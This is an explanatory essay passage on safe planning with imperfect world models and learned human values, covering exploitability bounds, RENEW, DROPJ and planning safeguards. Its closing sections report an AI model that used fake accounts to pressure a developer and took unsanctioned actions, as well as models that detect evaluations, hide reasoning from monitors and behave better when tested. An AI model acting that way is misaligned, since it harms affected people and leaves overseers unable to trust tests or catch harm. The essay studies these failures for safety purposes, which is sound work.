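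The same arithmetic applies to errors in what the robot has learned about its owner's values. Suppose its world model is perfect, and it compares a thousand kitchen arrangements that she would like equally well. If its estimates of how much she would like each one have errors with a standard deviation of 1, it will overrate the arrangement it ranks highest by 3.2. If the world model instead adds independent errors of the same size, the combined standard deviation is √2, and the robot will overrate its top choice by 4.6.

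Errors about values are also harder to notice than errors about physics. The robot can see that its prediction was wrong when a stack of plates falls. But if it hangs her pans from the ceiling as planned and she hates the result, it will find out only if she says so or it reads her face correctly.

### Why a small error can be enough

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, asked whether a world model could be wrong and still safe to plan with. They call a model exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies. If J is the reward a policy would really bring and Ĵ is the reward the model predicts, this means that there are two policies, π and π′, with

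J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Nearly every imperfect model is provably exploitable if the agent can adjust its policy smoothly, for instance by making one action slightly more likely. If some small adjustment raises the real reward and lowers the predicted one, the model ranks the policies before and after it in the wrong order. If no such adjustment exists for any policy, the model must rank every policy correctly, apart from trivial cases in which all policies get the same value. The result holds even if the agent considers only policies close to the best.

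The theorem also covers reward functions, so a learned model of the owner's values is exploitable unless it ranks policies exactly as she would. Restricting the agent to a fixed list of policies helps more with this problem than with errors in the world model, because for almost any such list, some imperfect reward function exists that never reverses her ranking of two policies. There is no such guarantee for world models.

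Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let ε be the largest reversal the builder will tolerate, and let rewards range from 0 to 1 per step. Let δ be the model's worst error in predicting what any single action will do, from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one. The agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. No reversal will exceed ε if this horizon is at most

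H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the builder tolerates a reversal worth one step's full reward, ε is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Worst error, δ | Safe horizon, in steps | Highest safe discount rate, γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 |

Planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate. A low average error doesn't help, because δ is the worst error anywhere. If the robot's model is perfect except that it assigns probability 0 to a ninth plate toppling the stack, when the true probability is 1, then δ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so an agent that plans beyond the safe horizon may still do well. It also assumes a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe.

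### Repairing a model with people's sense of what is possible

People can often see that a prediction is impossible even if they couldn't have made the right one themselves. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses this ability, along with people's core knowledge of objects, to repair world models. A person compares two clips generated by the model and picks the more realistic one.

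The researchers have to ask people which clip is more realistic, not which agent did better. In the paper's example, one clip shows an imagined agent crossing a maze in seven steps, and another shows an agent crossing it in three by going through a wall. People will pick the seven-step clip as more realistic, but if asked which agent did better, they may pick the one that went through the wall, and training on that answer would reinforce the error.

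When each clip shows a single step, the method predicts that a person will choose outcome A over outcome B with probability

P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

where P is the probability the world model gives to each outcome. If the model gives 0.6 to passing through the wall and 0.2 to stopping, the method predicts that a person will choose stopping only 25% of the time. She chooses it, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards stopping.

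RENEW saves effort by training three networks on the same data and asking most often about situations where their predictions disagree. The researchers tested it on maze models that had each learned from 500 recorded steps. The table gives the percentage of steps that the models predicted correctly after 1,600 answers:

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
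| 5×5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10×10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15×15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20×20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 answers to random questions made the model slightly worse, apparently because training overwrote things it already had right. RENEW cut the model's error by about a third. The approach takes too many answers to build a model from scratch, needing about a million to do as well as a thousand recorded steps.

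In these experiments, the answers came from a program that knew the true rules, not from people, who would make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, but not whether a planner stopped choosing bad plans. In the largest maze, about one prediction in twenty was still wrong after the repair, so a planner could still find many errors to exploit.

### Learning what is safe from preferences and reasons

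A perfectly realistic clip can show something terrible, so the robot also needs to know which outcomes people want. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ask people for their reasons as well as their preferences. They tested their method, DROPJ, on a car-racing video game in which driving on the grass counts as unsafe:

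1. A world model learns from 600 recorded games, which include some unsafe driving.
2. A person drives inside the learned simulator for about five minutes and leaves the road on purpose now and then.
3. She judges 500 pairs of short clips from this imagined driving. She says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which she prefers. A reward model learns from her answers.
4. In the real game, the car imagines many sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first part of it and plans again.

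The reasons affect how strongly each answer counts. If only the first clip is safe, the answer gets a label of 1. If both are safe and she prefers the first, it gets 0.75. Training adjusts the total rewards of the two clips, R₁ and R₂, to bring

1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

close to the label. A label of 0.75 is satisfied when the first clip's reward is higher by 1.1, but no finite gap fully satisfies a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the two apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that this makes the reward model put safety first. It shows only that safety answers pull harder on the training, which doesn't guarantee that the car will stay on the road.

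The car trained with DROPJ left the road significantly less often than cars that had learned from preferences alone. It also slowed down for bends, and it scored lower than the best of those cars. Answering took about an hour, and giving reasons added only a few minutes. A conventional RL agent that learned in the real game scored higher but spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training, whereas DROPJ's training added no unsafe steps to those already in the recordings.

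The method tolerated mistakes about taste much better than mistakes about safety. Corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips lowered the score only slightly, but the car's performance collapsed when more than 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. A second person who judged the same clips disagreed with the first on about 2% of the safety-critical pairs both had answered, so people can judge accurately enough when the hazard is grass. They might not be accurate enough when the question is whether a joke would hurt a guest.

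The car's concepts were also shallower than its driving suggested. It coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both. It had probably learned to stay on grey and avoid green.

A builder can use the reasons to rank several hazards, but the hazards interact. In a version with potholes and other cars, a car that gave less weight to grass drove onto it to keep well clear of potholes. When the researchers gave less weight to collisions, the car also hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them.

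### Safeguards during planning

One safeguard is to make the planner rely less on ratings based on little evidence. MOPO, a 2020 method that Bhamidipaty and colleagues summarise, lowers a plan's rating according to how much the predictions of several copies of the world model differ for that plan. Suppose the robot subtracts twice the standard deviation of the error. The best familiar plan from the earlier example then drops from 1.15 to 0.95 and the best strange one from 2.2 to 0.2, so the robot chooses the familiar plan. Another method, MOReL, stops a simulated sequence as soon as the uncertainty passes a threshold.

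Such caution also makes the robot reject good plans that are new, and it fails when the copies make the same mistake. If none of them was trained on tall stacks of plates, they may all predict that a tall stack will stand.

Smith and Winkler recommend what they call "disciplined skepticism", which means using Bayes' rule to move each rating towards the average for plans of its kind. If m is that average, τ is the standard deviation of the plans' true values and σ is that of the errors, then

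adjusted rating = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (rating − m)

When the true values vary as much as the errors do, a plan rated 3 above average is probably only 1.5 above average. The strange plans in the example all have a true value of −1, so the spread of their true values, τ, is 0 and their ratings all fall to −1. The robot needs a good estimate of how large its errors are, which is hardest to get for plans nobody has tried.

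Limiting the search is simpler. The robot can compare fewer plans, which reduces the overrating, or look fewer steps ahead, which keeps it within the safe horizon. It can also replan often, as the racing car does, so that it notices a wrong prediction before acting on the next one. But a robot that looks only a few steps ahead won't foresee that a running tap will flood the kitchen.

The robot can also show a person what it expects to happen and ask about it before acting. In ReQueST, an earlier method, people give feedback on imagined outcomes, and an optimiser finds the most informative ones to show them. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' experiments, the optimiser took more than three minutes to produce each 50-step clip, so a person waited about four hours for 75 clips. Letting the person drive in the simulator instead produced more varied clips in five minutes.

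The robot's owner can judge only the clips that the world model generates. If the model wrongly predicts that a tall stack of plates will stay upright, she will see a clip of the plates arriving safely. She may object anyway because she has carried plates before, so she is a useful check on errors that the robot can't detect itself.

### Checks on each part

A builder or an outside reviewer can test the parts separately:

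| Part | What to measure | What failure looks like | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicted and actual results of the plans the agent chooses, as well as random ones | Chosen plans regularly turn out worse than predicted | That the model ranks untried plans correctly, even if its average error is tiny |
| Concepts | Agreement with the owner's own similarity judgements, and behaviour when several surface features change together | The agent follows colour, texture or wording instead of the thing itself | That the agent cares about the concept, or that it will survive an ontology shift |
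| Inferred wants | Predictions of what she chooses once she has the facts and time to think | The agent treats her oversights and lapses as preferences | That the wants are right, since other wants could explain the same choices |
| Drives | What the agent does when it can get the reward without helping, for example by looking away or flattering | The reward rises while independent measures of people's welfare don't | How the drive will work when the agent has more power or nobody can catch it |
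| Moral rules | Verdicts on reworded cases, and on cases where breaking a rule pays | Rewording changes the verdict, or one kind of wrong replaces another | That the rules suit everyone affected, or that the agent will follow them unobserved |

Testing the robot's concepts before its drives lets a reviewer tell which part to repair. If the robot ignores a crying guest, it may lack the drive to comfort her, or it may not have recognised that she was crying.

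An agent that passes n independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 such tests, the rate could be as high as about 1%, so a robot that makes 500 decisions a day could still get about five of them wrong. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

### When the agent understands the people checking it

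An agent with a good model of people can predict what its overseers will approve. Suppose the robot again has a thousand plans that are all worth 0, and its owner's errors in rating them have a standard deviation of 1. The robot shows her the plan it expects her to rate highest. If its predictions have a correlation of ρ with her actual ratings, she will overrate that plan by 3.2 × ρ on average, which is 0.3 if the robot has a poor model of her (ρ = 0.1) and 2.9 if it has an excellent one (ρ = 0.9). Her approval therefore becomes less informative as the robot's model of her improves, even if the robot isn't trying to deceive her.

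Some agents have gone further and put pressure on people. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because training had improved them or because they had noticed the test.

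AISI's report of 2 December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), uses "monitorability" to mean how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. The monitor is often another AI model that reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

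Part of the problem is that agents can be aware of being watched. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them about a monitor.

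An agent can notice a test and still behave as it normally would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from its effect on behavior, and cites Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an investigation of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. cheema complains that Anthropic's wording is unclear and that the company says little about whether these choices became better or worse.

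Experiments that vary what the agent is told give mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose shortcut rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

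In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite gap, with all six models they studied doing worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. peralice's sentence came close to stating the purpose, which may be why it had such an effect. A test can therefore make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the agent thinks the test is for.

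The dangerous case is an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose a robot acts harmfully in 10% of real situations of some kind and in 10% of the tests it mistakes for them, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will fail about five in a thousand, but it would act harmfully in about a hundred of a thousand real situations.

To check whether an agent behaves differently when it is being tested, a builder can give it the same decision with and without signs of a test, and can compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The builder should also keep the people and programs that judge the final tests out of the training, so that the agent doesn't learn what they score highly.

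A more drastic option is to keep the model of the owner out of the planner. One part of the robot would infer what she wants, and the planner would receive only the result, so it couldn't choose plans based on how they would affect her judgement. But it also couldn't predict that reaching past her with a hot pan would make her jump.
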